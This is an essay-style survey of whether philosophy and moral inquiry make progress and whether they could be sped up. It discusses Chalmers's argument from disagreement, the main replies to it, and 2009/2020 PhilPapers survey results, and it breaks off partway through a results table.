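# Whether philosophy and moral inquiry make progress, and whether they can be sped up

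## What progress in philosophy and ethics would mean

Philosophy deals with questions such as how the mind relates to the body, what people can know, whether there is a god and what makes an act right. Many of these questions are more than two thousand years old, and philosophers still disagree about the answers. Metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it works and what it can achieve, considers whether philosophy improves despite this disagreement, and in what respect. In ethics, there is also the question of whether morality itself improves. Societies that once kept slaves or bound girls' feet gave these practices up, and people disagree about whether such changes made morality better or only different. If either kind of improvement is possible, a further question is whether anyone could speed it up.

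David Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) separates three questions that people tend to confuse. The Existence Question is whether philosophy makes progress at all, the Comparison Question is whether it makes as much as science does, and the Explanation Question is why it doesn't make more. Someone who points to the gains since Plato and someone who complains that physics has done far better can both be right. Chalmers thinks philosophy has obviously made some progress, but argues that philosophers have converged on their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. He defines a field's big questions as those its members would list as such at a given time. For philosophy, these would include free will, the mind and the body, God, knowledge of the external world and the principles of morality.

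### Measures of progress, and the case of free will

Answering any of Chalmers's questions requires some idea of what would count as progress, but the literature offers surprisingly few definitions. In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton observe that pessimists tend to name something progress requires and show that philosophy lacks it, while optimists name something that would be enough for progress and show that philosophy has it, and that both can be right. They also borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between what constitutes progress and what merely promotes it. A larger budget or a better journal may promote progress in philosophy, but neither is itself a better understanding of free will.

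Free will is a good test case because its recent history can be told briefly. The old problem is whether people can act freely, in the sense that makes blame fair, if determinism is true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Compatibilists think they can, and incompatibilists disagree. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians, hold that people are free and so determinism is false, while others conclude that nobody is free. Many compatibilists and incompatibilists used to accept that a person is to blame only if he could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked that principle with a story. Black wants Jones to perform some act and stands ready to manipulate Jones's brain at the first sign that Jones will choose differently. Jones chooses the act on his own, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems blameworthy.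 Some incompatibilists answered that Jones did have an alternative, if only a small one. Others gave up the principle and adopted what is now called source incompatibilism, the view that determinism rules out blame because it means that the person is not the real source of the act.

Suppose first that progress means accepting true answers. The simplest version of this measure fails even for science, because one false theory can improve on another, as Niels Bohr's model of the atom improved on its predecessor. Philosophers of science therefore speak of truthlikeness, which depends on how much a theory covers as well as how accurate it is. The claim that the Earth is a sphere is strictly false, but it is more truthlike than the true claim that the Earth is not flat, because it is so much more informative. Nobody can apply this measure to free will without first solving the problem, since a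 drift towards compatibilism is progress if compatibilism is true and regress if libertarianism is true.

Knowledge is a stricter standard, because a true belief held on poor grounds does not qualify. Many epistemologists hold that a person loses justification for a belief on learning that enough equally competent and well-informed people reject it. If so, compatibilists may be right about free will and still not know that they are. (Some theories of justification avoid this result, such as those on which a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produced it.) Philosophers also disagree about whose knowledge counts. Herman Cappelen, an optimist, compares philosophy to searching a haystack for a gold coin, where "we" have found the coin once one searcher has it. Chalmers thinks that a community of experts in serious disagreement does not collectively know the answer, even if some of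 its members do, and Dellsén and colleagues also think that the community is the right unit. By that standard, the free will debate has produced little knowledge of the main answer, though quite a lot about which arguments for it work.

Convergence requires agreement but not justification. Chalmers defines it as the increase in agreement on an answer between the start and the end of a period. To measure agreement, he suggests a variant of Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Full agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The questions must be ones that were big when the period began, since a question counts as big today partly because people disagree about it. Chalmers's own measure of progress is convergence to the truth, because a profession can also converge on a mistake.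 On free will, compatibilism now has a majority but is nowhere near a consensus, and the trend is uncertain because nobody surveyed philosophers about it in 1909.

Philosophy fares better when progress is measured by understanding. *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, by Dellsén, Firing and colleagues, defines understanding something as accurately and comprehensively representing what it depends on and what depends on it. On this account, philosophy makes progress when its research puts people in a position to understand more, even if they don't actually do so. A sound result in a forgotten journal still counts because somebody can look it up, and it counts even if nobody is justified in believing it. If Frankfurt's argument works, his paper made progress by letting readers see that blame does not depend on having alternatives. If it fails, the progress came from the critics who showed why.

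Philosophy can also make progress by eliminating positions through argument. Chalmers calls it eliminative progress when refined versions of a view replace crude ones. When he informally asked philosophers for arguments that nearly all of them regard as successful, Frankfurt's was among the candidates. Yet if Frankfurt's argument succeeds, it removes only one route to incompatibilism, and source incompatibilism remains. Philosophers disagree about how much such a result is worth. Daniel Stoljar, who defends a "reasonable optimism" about philosophy, counts the rejection of a thesis as a solution if it resolves the problem at hand. A critic can reply that this is progress but not much, because learning that one answer is wrong is usually less informative than learning which is right.

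On free will, philosophers have made the most progress in mapping the options. They now distinguish positions that nobody had stated a century ago, and they know what each requires its defenders to accept. Chalmers thinks that many debates about free will are partly verbal because the parties use key terms in different senses, and sorting out those senses is also mapping. Helen Beebee holds that all philosophical progress is this sort of work. On her view, which she takes from David Lewis, philosophers make progress by finding coherent sets of views that survive examination, and asking which set is best leads to no further progress. Dellsén and colleagues object that philosophy could then progress while its theories became steadily less accurate.

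Chalmers accepts a plurality of measures while giving truth a certain priority. But a list of measures alone is not enough to decide whether funding a project that would produce a new distinction would advance philosophy more than funding one that would produce a refutation. Some people also doubt that the amount of progress matters so much. Tallis, in *The ‘P’ Word*, holds that insoluble problems wake people from habits of thought, and that this is worth having for its own sake. But his view gives little help to a reader who wants to know whether an answer will arrive in time.

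### Moral theory, moral belief and conduct

"Moral progress" is a looser term still, because it can mean improvement in at least three things. The first is moral theory, the work of philosophers on what makes acts right and what people owe one another. The second is a society's moral beliefs, meaning what most of its members think about matters such as slavery or the treatment of animals. The third is what people and institutions do, including what the law permits.

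Moral ideas, law, public opinion and conduct don't always improve together. Jeremy Bentham wrote a defence of legalising sex between men around 1785 but left it unpublished. Parliament legalised it in England and Wales in 1967, and then only in private and for men over 21. Law can also change before public opinion does. Britain suspended hanging for murder in 1965, while most of the public still wanted it. And conduct can improve with hardly any change in moral outlook. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) cites the fall in European murder rates since about 1450, which the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell attribute largely to states becoming better at keeping the peace.

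Whether that fall was moral progress depends on the definition. On what Sauer and colleagues call the broad conception, any morally desirable change qualifies. On a narrow one, such as Buchanan and Powell's, people must have brought the change about at least partly by exercising or improving their moral capacities, so a tyrant's death from cancer does not count. The definition also affects what would count as speeding up moral progress. Better policing might do so in the broad sense without advancing moral inquiry.

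Moral progress may not run in order from theory to belief to law. Michele Moody-Adams describes progress in practices as people applying moral insights they have already gained, but Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* challenges this picture. In *The dynamics of moral progress*, Hermann argues from the abolition of slavery that changes in belief and changes in institutions are deeply intertwined. Philosophers may even follow society. Chalmers mentions the equality of all people as a question on which agreement among philosophers plausibly reflects agreement in society at large. If philosophers usually follow in this way, faster moral philosophy would not by itself speed up moral change.

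### If there are moral truths, and if there are not

Calling a change progress implies that it is an improvement, which raises the question of what makes one morality better than another. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, slavery was wrong even where everybody approved of it, and moral beliefs improve by coming closer to such truths. Realism does not guarantee that beliefs will improve. People might be unable to discover the truths, and if earlier generations were confident but badly mistaken about morality, the present one may be too.

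Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. Some think that moral judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs, some that they are beliefs but all false, and some that they are true only relative to a culture or a point of view. Anti-realism is compatible with moral progress, though some relativists conclude that moralities merely change, since there is no common standard for comparing them. Philip Kitcher holds that the function of morality is to make up for failures of altruism, and that norms can get better at this. Catherine Wilson models moral progress on scientific progress, and judges one moral framework better than another for its theoretical advantages, without supposing that it mirrors external truths. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, defends a theory of moral progress and argues that realism cannot account for it.

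Realists and anti-realists can use the same method. Reflective equilibrium, a term that John Rawls introduced, is the practice of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. For example, the principle that one should always produce the most happiness conflicts with the judgment that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. A person who holds both revises or abandons whichever seems less secure, then tests the result against further cases. A realist can regard the resulting fit as evidence that a moral view is true. Some anti-realists think a moral view's correctness consists only in this fit.

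Realists and anti-realists can differ about what follows when two careful people start from different moral judgments and reach different conclusions. A realist has to say that at least one of them is wrong and that inquiry should go on, while an anti-realist may say that both have finished. So the question "how long until ethics has its answers?" means something slightly different to each, although both can make sense of reaching those answers sooner.

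### What speeding up would involve

The simplest way to speed up inquiry is to hire more philosophers and fund more years of research. Output might not grow in proportion, since the thousandth person to work on a problem may add less than the tenth. Existing philosophers could also choose questions whose answers somebody needs, or publish what they know in a form that others can use. Better methods would help them get more done in an hour, as formal logic did for some problems. Machines might do some or all of the work. Chalmers considers the possibility that humans are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions, in which case enhanced humans or artificial minds might answer them. The remaining option is to leave the pace of inquiry unchanged and postpone decisions that depend on philosophical answers until the answers arrive.

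*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) points out that anyone who can identify past cases of moral progress can also study how they came about and how to hasten or sustain others.

Progress on some philosophical questions may be urgent. Nick Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) proposed a kind of philosophy aimed at prediction, because technology was advancing so quickly. *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machines that surpass human intelligence, has a section in its last chapter headed "Philosophy with a deadline". The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 29* summarises the argument. A discovery makes information available earlier, so its value is the value of having that information sooner. This is small for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer. It may be very large for questions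 about how to build advanced AI safely, because a late answer could be useless. Bostrom therefore advised leaving the timeless problems for later and working on the urgent ones. Ord's essay *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure* raises the related worry that we lack the wisdom to keep from destroying ourselves, and suggests trying to advance wisdom ahead of technical power, by hastening the one or slowing the other. Bostrom's advice works only if the urgent questions can be separated from the timeless ones. That is doubtful in ethics, because anyone deciding what a very powerful machine should aim at needs some view, however provisional, of what is worth aiming at.

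## The argument from disagreement, and the replies to it

Whether philosophers could answer an urgent question in time depends partly on why they haven't answered so many old ones. People who doubt that philosophy makes much progress usually point to the disagreement among philosophers, and Chalmers has stated their case most carefully. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* concludes that philosophers have not achieved "large collective convergence to the truth" on their big questions. Chalmers allows that single thinkers or small schools may have reached the truth without the profession following them, and that philosophers may have converged on smaller questions and a little on the big ones. If the drift towards atheism and physicalism (the view that everything, minds included, is physical) is a drift towards the truth, he guesses that perhaps 10 to 20% more philosophers in 2009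 than in 1809 had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809.

### The two premises

Chalmers calls convergence "large" if it is as large as the convergence in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. He leaves out the social sciences, where, as in philosophy, there is less agreement. His argument has two premises. The empirical premise is that there has not been large collective convergence on the big questions of philosophy. The bridging premise is that without large collective convergence on these questions, there has not been large collective convergence to the truth about them.

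The bridging premise can be denied when philosophy is compared with science, even though it looks like a truism. If agreement rose over a century by 50 points in physics and 10 in philosophy, but physicists had mostly converged on errors and philosophers on truths, then philosophers would have converged less than physicists overall but more on the truth. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because scientists who agree are at least as likely to be right as philosophers who agree. Since most past scientific theories turned out to be strictly false, he poses the big questions as choices between a few broad options, so that scientists can settle on the right option even when the details of their theory are wrong.

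A proper test of the empirical premise would require surveys of philosophers and scientists repeated over two centuries, and nobody carried them out. One of the two substitutes Chalmers uses is a 2009 survey in which the leading view had less than 60% support on 23 of 30 questions. The survey measures agreement at only one moment, and some of its questions are modern. But he identifies eight questions that were already major in the past, and only two of them (God and the external world) had a view with more than 60% support.

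The other substitute is a comparison of two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 problems, and in 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more, while philosophers had reached universal agreement on none of Russell's and had come close on almost none. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hilbert thought a good problem should be difficult but not completely inaccessible, whereas Russell was introducing beginners to problems famous for remaining unsolved. A better comparison would use problems that philosophers of 1900 expected to solve. Still, the choice of problems probably does not explain such a wide gap.

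Chalmers also considers whether the sciences merely began with more agreement, which would leave them less room to converge. He doubts it, since scientists also disagreed about the big questions of their day. To meet the objection that physics used to be part of philosophy, he suggests measuring convergence from 1809 or 1909, after the two had separated.

### Why arguments rarely produce agreement

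Chalmers looks first to philosophy's methods to explain the disagreement. Mathematical proofs and scientific experiments start from axioms and observations that nearly everyone in the field accepts. He calls a premise a consensus premise if the community thinks that denying it would count very heavily against a view, and he calls an argument decisive if it relies only on such premises and on equally secure inferences. Philosophers have few decisive arguments. They can take consensus premises from mathematics and science, but to get from a fact about neurons to a conclusion about free will they need a further premise, which their opponents reject.

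For example, the argument from zombies, which Chalmers himself has defended at length, has made physicalism more sophisticated without eliminating it. A zombie in the philosophers' sense is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. The argument has three premises: zombies are conceivable; if they are conceivable, they are possible; and if they are possible, the physical facts do not settle the facts about consciousness, and physicalism is false. The argument is valid, but physicalists can deny a premise. In the 2009 survey, 16% of respondents held that zombies are inconceivable, 36% that they are conceivable but impossible, and 23% that they are possible. A physicalist who denies the second premise has to explain why conceivability misleads us in this case, and physicalists have worked out elaborate explanations.

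The arguments that do persuade nearly everyone tend to have negative conclusions. Edmund Gettier's 1963 counterexamples convinced the profession that justified true belief is not always knowledge, but philosophers still disagree about what knowledge is.

People seem harder to persuade when they already hold a view. Chalmers told The Philosophers' Magazine that he had won more people over to the "extended mind", the idea that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind, than he had with his arguments against physicalism. He suspects this is because few people already had a view about extended minds. His experience fits psychological research on myside bias, the tendency to gather and judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. Smith (2024) reviews this research in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*. In a 1979 study, supporters and opponents of the death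 penalty read the same two fictitious reports, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. Each side found the report it agreed with more convincing. Later researchers found that intelligent people are no less prone to this bias than others.

Keren argues in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy* that Chalmers has misdescribed what makes premises easy to deny. Scientists also rely on philosophical assumptions, such as the existence of an external world. If philosophical claims were so implausible that anyone could easily reject them, people could reject well-replicated experiments just as easily. Keren's explanation is that philosophers want to understand a problem, and exploring what follows from denying an obvious premise is a good way to do that, whereas a chemist who did the same would no longer be doing chemistry. This explanation fits scepticism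 about the external world well, but it fits the zombie argument less well, because no science depends on whether conceivability is a guide to possibility, and physicalists who deny that it is a guide usually think the denial is true as well as instructive.

### Seven explanations

Premise denial raises a further question, because it doesn't tell us why philosophers have so few secure premises. Chalmers weighs seven deeper explanations.

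Philosophers' favourite reply is that once people find a reliable method for answering some kind of question, they found a new science and stop calling the question philosophical, so only unanswered questions remain in philosophy. Chalmers thinks this is partly right, but the new sciences have often left the original question unanswered. Psychologists, for example, have not settled how the mind relates to the body. The reply also doesn't explain what makes any particular question hard, even if it explains why the remaining questions are hard as a group.

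Perhaps some questions have no true answer to converge on. Chalmers is sympathetic to this view of ethics and of parts of ontology, the study of what exists. But philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral truths, and he finds it implausible that no philosophical question has an answer. Verbal disputes, in which the parties mean different things by the same word, are also common. But when philosophers clear one up, they often find a real disagreement underneath, and Chalmers thinks it is not very plausible that disputes over the mind–body problem, or over many questions about what people ought to do, are merely verbal.

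Distance from data doesn't easily explain why philosophers disagree so much. Nobody can observe whether an act is wrong, but physicists and geologists agree on a great deal about the very small and the distant past, and mathematicians need hardly any observations. Someone could reply that axioms are the mathematician's data, but they would then have to explain why philosophers have nothing comparable.

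Social factors clearly affect what philosophers believe. W. V. Quine attacked the analytic–synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true because of their meaning alone from sentences whose truth also depends on the world. Chalmers thinks Quine's standing in the profession helped make the distinction unpopular for decades. Smith cites a remark by the philosopher G. A. Cohen that most of his contemporaries at Oxford accepted the distinction, while those who studied at Harvard, where Quine taught, mostly did not. But science has powerful professors too. Philosophers may be rewarded more than scientists for dissent, though Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such differences explain why biologists could sequence the human genome while the mind–body problem remains open.

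The last two explanations concern the human mind. The psychological explanation is that something about our minds stops us from recognising philosophical truths. The evolutionary explanation is that natural selection never favoured philosophical ability. It didn't favour ability in abstract mathematics either, so the evolutionary explanation needs a psychological account of how philosophy differs from mathematics. Colin McGinn offers a psychological account in which human minds understand complex things by seeing how simple elements combine to make them. He thinks this approach doesn't work on philosophical problems, though a different kind of mind might find them easy.

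Chalmers concludes that all seven explanations may be partly right but that together they leave the main thing unexplained. A full explanation would need to show what is special about philosophical questions and why beings like us fail to converge on them. He compares the questions to a lock and us to a key that does not quite fit. Only anti-realism and distance from data address what is special about the questions, but anti-realism applies to just some of them and distance from data comes close to restating the problem. McGinn's proposal at least has the form of a full explanation, though it is hard to see how a human being could check it.

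Van Inwagen argues that the limit lies in human ability. Answering the big questions must take some level of ability. If humans were far above that level, they would have made more progress, and it would be a coincidence if they were only just at it, so they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans seem to be only just good enough to answer a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, so it would be less of a coincidence than van Inwagen supposes if the same were true of philosophy. He regards the matter as open. It matters to anyone hoping to speed philosophy up, because hiring more people would not help with questions that no human can answer.

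### Two stronger forms of scepticism

Dietrich (2011) argues in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* that philosophy has not advanced at all. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. Aristotle faints from shock after learning in a physics lecture that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and in a biology class that he was completely wrong about spontaneous generation. Then he goes to a metaphysics class, follows it easily and points out the professor's mistakes. Dietrich also contrasts what physicists and philosophers read. Physicists accept relativity and learn it from modern accounts, so they don't need to argue over the wording of Einstein's papers, while philosophers still study Frege and Wittgenstein line by line.

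Colleagues tell Dietrich that philosophers now have powerful new concepts and know that slavery is wrong. He answers that the concepts have not led to any theory that most philosophers accept as true, and that activists and politicians changed people's minds about slavery while philosophers had to catch up. Philosophers still disagree about why slavery is wrong, and he thinks that if they had any job to do, it was to explain why. He compares those who deny all this to patients with anosognosia, who do not realise that they are blind or paralysed.

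The Aristotle story supports a weaker conclusion than Dietrich draws from it. Aristotle might keep up in a class on virtue ethics, but he would be as lost in a seminar on modal logic as in the physics lecture, and Dietrich concedes that Aristotle could not have imagined such logics. Dietrich also counts only widely accepted true theories as progress, so refuting a standard definition of knowledge does not count. By that standard, "no progress" means little more than "no agreement". The comparison with anosognosia adds nothing, because one could make it about any opponent, including one who was right. Dietrich explains the lack of progress by claiming that philosophical problems are clashes between points of view, each of which yields its own answer. That claim is itself a philosophical theory, so by his reasoning nobody will ever establish it.

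Van Inwagen's pessimism is about arguments. In his 2003 Gifford Lectures, on whether the existence of evil disproves the existence of God, he proposed a test for when a philosophical argument fails. He thought it too strict to require that an argument convert a determined opponent. Instead, he imagined an ideal proponent and an ideal opponent debating the argument before ideal agnostics, who have no opinion on the conclusion but would like to know whether it is true. The argument succeeds if the agnostics come to believe the conclusion. Van Inwagen holds that the argument from evil fails this test and that every other argument for a substantive philosophical thesis probably fails it too.

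*Evil and Philosophical Failure* finds it odd that van Inwagen objected to stricter tests because no philosophical argument would pass them, yet accepts the same result from his own test. Alexander adds that, if van Inwagen is right, anyone who starts out agnostic about a philosophical thesis should stay agnostic forever. In *Philosophical success*, Hanna (2014) proposes a different criterion, under which some arguments succeed.

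Chalmers's more basic objection is that all the evidence comes from actual philosophers, who are so far from ideal that we cannot infer from their disagreements how ideal agnostics would respond. He suggests asking instead whether an argument would persuade every competent agnostic, using a standard of competence that many real philosophers meet. Few arguments for positive conclusions seem to pass even this test, because the best philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as everyone else. So the evidence supports a more modest version of van Inwagen's claim, about how far arguments have persuaded competent people so far, and leaves open whether a sound argument for one of the big answers has already been published.

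### Has there really been so little convergence?

Stoljar denies the empirical premise. He thinks people overlook solved problems because a new problem has taken over the old name. On his account, today's mind–body problem is a successor to the one Descartes posed, and philosophers have solved Descartes's problem and broadly agree on the solution. He says the same of many other problems. Chalmers could not dismiss such cases as irrelevant, because his own measure of progress uses the questions that were big at the start of a period.

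Stoljar's other main argument concerns what he calls boundary problems. Dellsén and colleagues give his example, a puzzle of Quine's about meaning. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

- There are facts about what words mean.
- If there are such facts, people's behaviour settles all of them.
- If there are such facts, people's behaviour does not settle all of them.

According to Stoljar, philosophers now generally reject the second claim, and that solves the problem, even though it leaves open what does settle the facts about meaning.

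The dispute over successor problems depends heavily on how finely one divides questions. Descartes thought of matter as nothing but extension in space, and hardly anyone now asks how a mind could be joined to matter of that kind. But he would recognise the broader question of how conscious experience fits into the physical world, which philosophers have not answered. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that controversies about the mind have stayed essentially the same since the seventeenth century, and that Stoljar misses this because he avoids historical evidence. Also, if philosophers may count every superseded version of a problem as solved, so may scientists, who have a great many. Stoljar could therefore be right that philosophers have converged more than Chalmers believes, even if they have converged much less than scientists. That would do little to undermine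 his optimism, which does not require philosophy to progress as fast as physics.

Bryan Frances suggests that philosophers agree about more than they notice. They write papers about what they dispute, because a thesis that everyone accepts gives them little to write about. Any survey of well-known controversies will therefore make the profession look more divided than it is. This is a good reply to Dietrich, but Chalmers can accept most of it, since he already grants that philosophers have converged on many smaller claims. To answer him, Frances would need to find unnoticed agreement on questions that philosophers once thought central.

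### Is convergence what philosophers should want?

Even if both premises are true, they don't show that philosophy has made little progress unless philosophical progress consists in convergence to the truth, or convergence is at least a good sign of progress. Dellsén and colleagues find that disagreement threatens progress directly only if progress means gaining knowledge, because only then do philosophers have to be justified in what they believe. If progress means getting closer to the truth, solving problems or gaining understanding, a community could make progress while its members continued to disagree. Any account of progress also needs a way to weigh gains against losses when half the community improves and the other half gets worse.

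Disagreement also limits how much philosophers can have understood. If understanding means representing accurately what something depends on, then two philosophers with incompatible accounts of what moral responsibility depends on cannot both have understood it fully. Keren replies that people can improve their understanding without completing it. Copernicus was wrong to think that the Earth's orbit is circular, but he understood the heavens better than Ptolemy did. In the same way, philosophers on both sides of the free will debate may have learned which questions matter and how the positions are connected, even if neither side has the answer.

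Keren goes further and argues that understanding is the main thing philosophers are after. He imagines that scientists have discovered a pattern of brain activity that occurs only when a person is entertaining a true philosophical proposition. By scanning somebody who was thinking about moral realism, they could find out whether it was true, but nobody would learn why. Philosophers can join one of two societies. Members of the Association of Really Good Opaque Philosophy get answers from the scanner without understanding them. Members of the Association of Really Good Familiar Philosophy keep arguing and improve their understanding, but are unlikely to find the answers. Keren would join the second, and so would most of the philosophers he has asked, though he admits he hasn't tested this rigorously. He also notes that mathematicians often prove a theorem again in a different way, which would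 make little sense if they only wanted to know that it was true.

The thought experiment shows what philosophers enjoy and perhaps why they chose the profession, but it shows less about what everyone else needs from them. A legislator deciding whether to ban a method of killing lobsters would learn more from the scanner than from a better understanding of the problem of animal minds. Keren may well be right about the aim of philosophy as a practice, but people outside it could still reasonably complain that they are not getting answers.

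Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, questions whether convergence would be good. She describes two very large, very long-lived philosophical communities. In one, nearly everybody agrees on the central questions. They might all hold, for instance, that free will is compatible with determinism and that morality consists entirely in maximising pleasure, and argue only about which version of each view is best. In the other, philosophers defend every position imaginable, and no consensus lasts long. Helton finds it obvious that something has gone wrong in the first community, but thinks the second might be flourishing.

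Helton tests this intuition against several attempts to explain it away. It does not seem to come from a preference for the familiar, since many philosophers are embarrassed by how much they disagree now. She still has the intuition after stipulating that nobody in the first community suppresses dissent and that its members reached their views through good arguments. Some philosophers do not share the intuition. Helton replies that it is very hard to imagine how a large community using anything like our present methods could reach lasting agreement through good reasons, however skilled its members became. She concludes that either convergence is a sign that a philosophical community has gone wrong, or our methods are so crude that we are still in a "pre-philosophical" age, much as people before modern science were in a pre-scientific one. She calls the second possibility philosophical primitivism.

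Many readers will find the intuition weak. Chemists have long agreed that water contains hydrogen and oxygen, without this counting against them. People may be suspicious of philosophical unanimity because in the past it usually came from a church or a state, and that history is hard to set aside by stipulation. A pessimist can also accept Helton's second option. Chalmers comes near to it when he writes that any methods capable of settling the big questions will have to go well beyond those of the past century. If primitivism is true, more funding for philosophy as it is now practised would not bring agreement closer.

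Smith asks whether agreement among philosophers, if they reached it, would be a sign of truth. She starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, each with probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from n. As the group grows, this probability approaches 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below 0.5. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time when p is 0.6 and about 2% of the time when p is 0.4.

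Smith thinks that philosophers are independent enough for the theorem to apply, because they seldom adopt a view on someone else's say-so. Her doubt is about p, because if myside bias leads people to confirm what they already believed, p depends on how many of them started out with the right answer, and one cannot find that out without knowing the answer. She concludes that, for most philosophical questions, the fact that a majority holds a view gives us no reason to believe it. Scientists have the same bias, but they agree more about what counts as evidence and can often collect data that settle the matter.

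This leaves the bridging premise standing, because that premise concerns what follows when philosophers do not converge. Smith calls her conclusion good news because it frees philosophers from a standard they could never meet, but for anyone who wants answers, it is worse news than Chalmers's conclusion. When philosophers divide between incompatible views, many of them must be wrong, and if Smith is right, a future consensus would not show that they had stopped being wrong. But she may be too pessimistic. Some philosophers give up views to which they were publicly committed, as Frank Jackson did when he abandoned his own argument against physicalism. Smith treats such conversions as rare exceptions. But if many of them led to a consensus, it would be hard to attribute that consensus to people's prior opinions, so it would be better evidence than a consensus among people who had agreed from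 the start.

### What disagreement shows about knowledge

Van Inwagen's remarks suggest that, where experts disagree enough, none of them knows the answer. Chalmers disagrees, and says that he would still know he was conscious, and could still use that fact as a premise, however many of his peers denied it. This example favours his case, because very few philosophical claims are that secure. A compatibilist, for instance, can hardly say the same about compatibilism. But the view that disagreement destroys knowledge also has a difficulty, because epistemologists disagree about it, and so if it is true, none of them knows that it is.

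The argument from disagreement makes a much better case that philosophers do not collectively know the answers to the big questions than that nobody knows them, which it does not show on its own. Chalmers thinks that philosophers have gained plenty of collective knowledge on smaller matters, such as which arguments bear on which conclusions. When a question seriously divides the experts, he thinks collective knowledge is possible only in special circumstances, such as when the community defers to the members who know. Philosophers rarely defer to one another on big questions, so if one of them discovers an answer, it is unlikely to become collective knowledge.

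This distinction matters in practice. Suppose a philosopher worked out years ago exactly which animals can suffer and published a sound argument. A government that consulted the experts today would still hear several incompatible answers and have no good way of telling which was right. For the government, this is hardly better than if nobody knew. If many questions are in this state, philosophers could find answers faster without anyone else benefiting, because the slow step would be convincing other people.

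### What each side should expect to find

Chalmers predicts that, if surveyed today, philosophers would agree much less about the questions their field listed as central a century ago than scientists would about theirs. If historians first restated the old philosophical problems exactly as their authors understood them, Stoljar should expect most philosophers today to give the same answers, whereas Slezak should expect them to divide along the old lines. To test Frances's claim, researchers would need to draw theses at random from textbooks and journals, instead of choosing famous controversies, and see how many nearly everyone accepts.

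Dietrich thinks that scientists are no more willing than philosophers to admit defeat, but that younger scientists take up the better theory, whereas no philosophical theory ever wins in this way. Arthur Lovejoy, in a 1916 address quoted by Dellsén and colleagues, complained that philosophers discard the fashionable views of the previous generation and that the next generation revives them. If Dietrich and Lovejoy are right, surveys repeated over several decades should show opinion wandering or going in circles. A steady movement in one direction that continued after the philosophers who began it had retired would count against them, though fashions can also last a long time.

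Researchers could also track which philosophers change their minds, and in which direction. If myside bias is as strong as Smith believes, philosophers with firm early convictions should seldom give them up, and those who do should not all move the same way. Experimenters could approximate van Inwagen's debate by having skilled advocates argue both sides of a question before people with no opinion on it. His test involves ideal agnostics, so no result would refute him, but he would have less reason for pessimism if real audiences regularly favored the same side.

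Keren's view and the understanding account that Dellsén and colleagues describe are harder to check, but both imply that if philosophers have come to understand free will better, compatibilists and incompatibilists should be able to state each other's best arguments accurately. The two sides should also largely agree on which premise each has to deny, even while they disagree about whether that premise is true.

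## What surveys of professional philosophers show

Two surveys provide numbers for checking a few of these predictions. In November 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers, who set up PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, asked the staff of 99 philosophy departments 30 questions. In October 2020 they asked the same 30 questions again and added 70 more. The two surveys are only eleven years apart, which is a short time for questions this old.

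### Who took part and how they answered

For the first survey, described in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014), Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 departments, and 931 of them (47.2%) completed it. Of the 99 departments, 89 were doctoral departments in English-speaking countries that scored at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of philosophy departments. The organisers chose the other ten for their similar strength in analytic philosophy, the tradition of Russell and Quine that dominates English-speaking departments.

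Each question offered two to four short labels, such as "God: theism or atheism?" Respondents could "accept" a label or "lean toward" it. They could also accept both or neither, call the question too unclear to answer, deny that there was a fact of the matter, or say that they were undecided or didn't know the issue well enough. The published shares combine those who accept a view with those who lean toward it, and group the remaining responses under "other".

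In 2020 the organisers wrote to 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. They contacted the regular faculty of departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US that had a bachelor's programme and at least four members, plus philosophers in similar departments elsewhere who publish in English. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, everyone had to answer 40 main questions and ten of the 60 additional ones, and about half answered all 100. The new form also made it easier to endorse several answers, so the shares on some questions add up to more than 100%.

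Combining respondents who accept a view with those who only lean toward it hides differences in how firmly they hold views on different questions. In 2009, 61.9% accepted atheism outright and 11.0% leaned toward it. Only about a quarter accepted exactly one of the three main theories of what makes acts right outright (9.9% deontology, 9.7% consequentialism and 5.6% virtue ethics).

### From the external world to Newcomb's problem

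The table gives the 2020 results for ten of the main questions. The percentages leave out people who skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it.

| Question | Leading answer | Rival answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a world outside the mind that people can know about? | Yes (non-sceptical realism) 79.5 | Idealism 6.6, scepticism 5.4 | 9.8 |
| Can people know some things independently of experience? | Yes 72.8 | No 18.5 | 8.7 |
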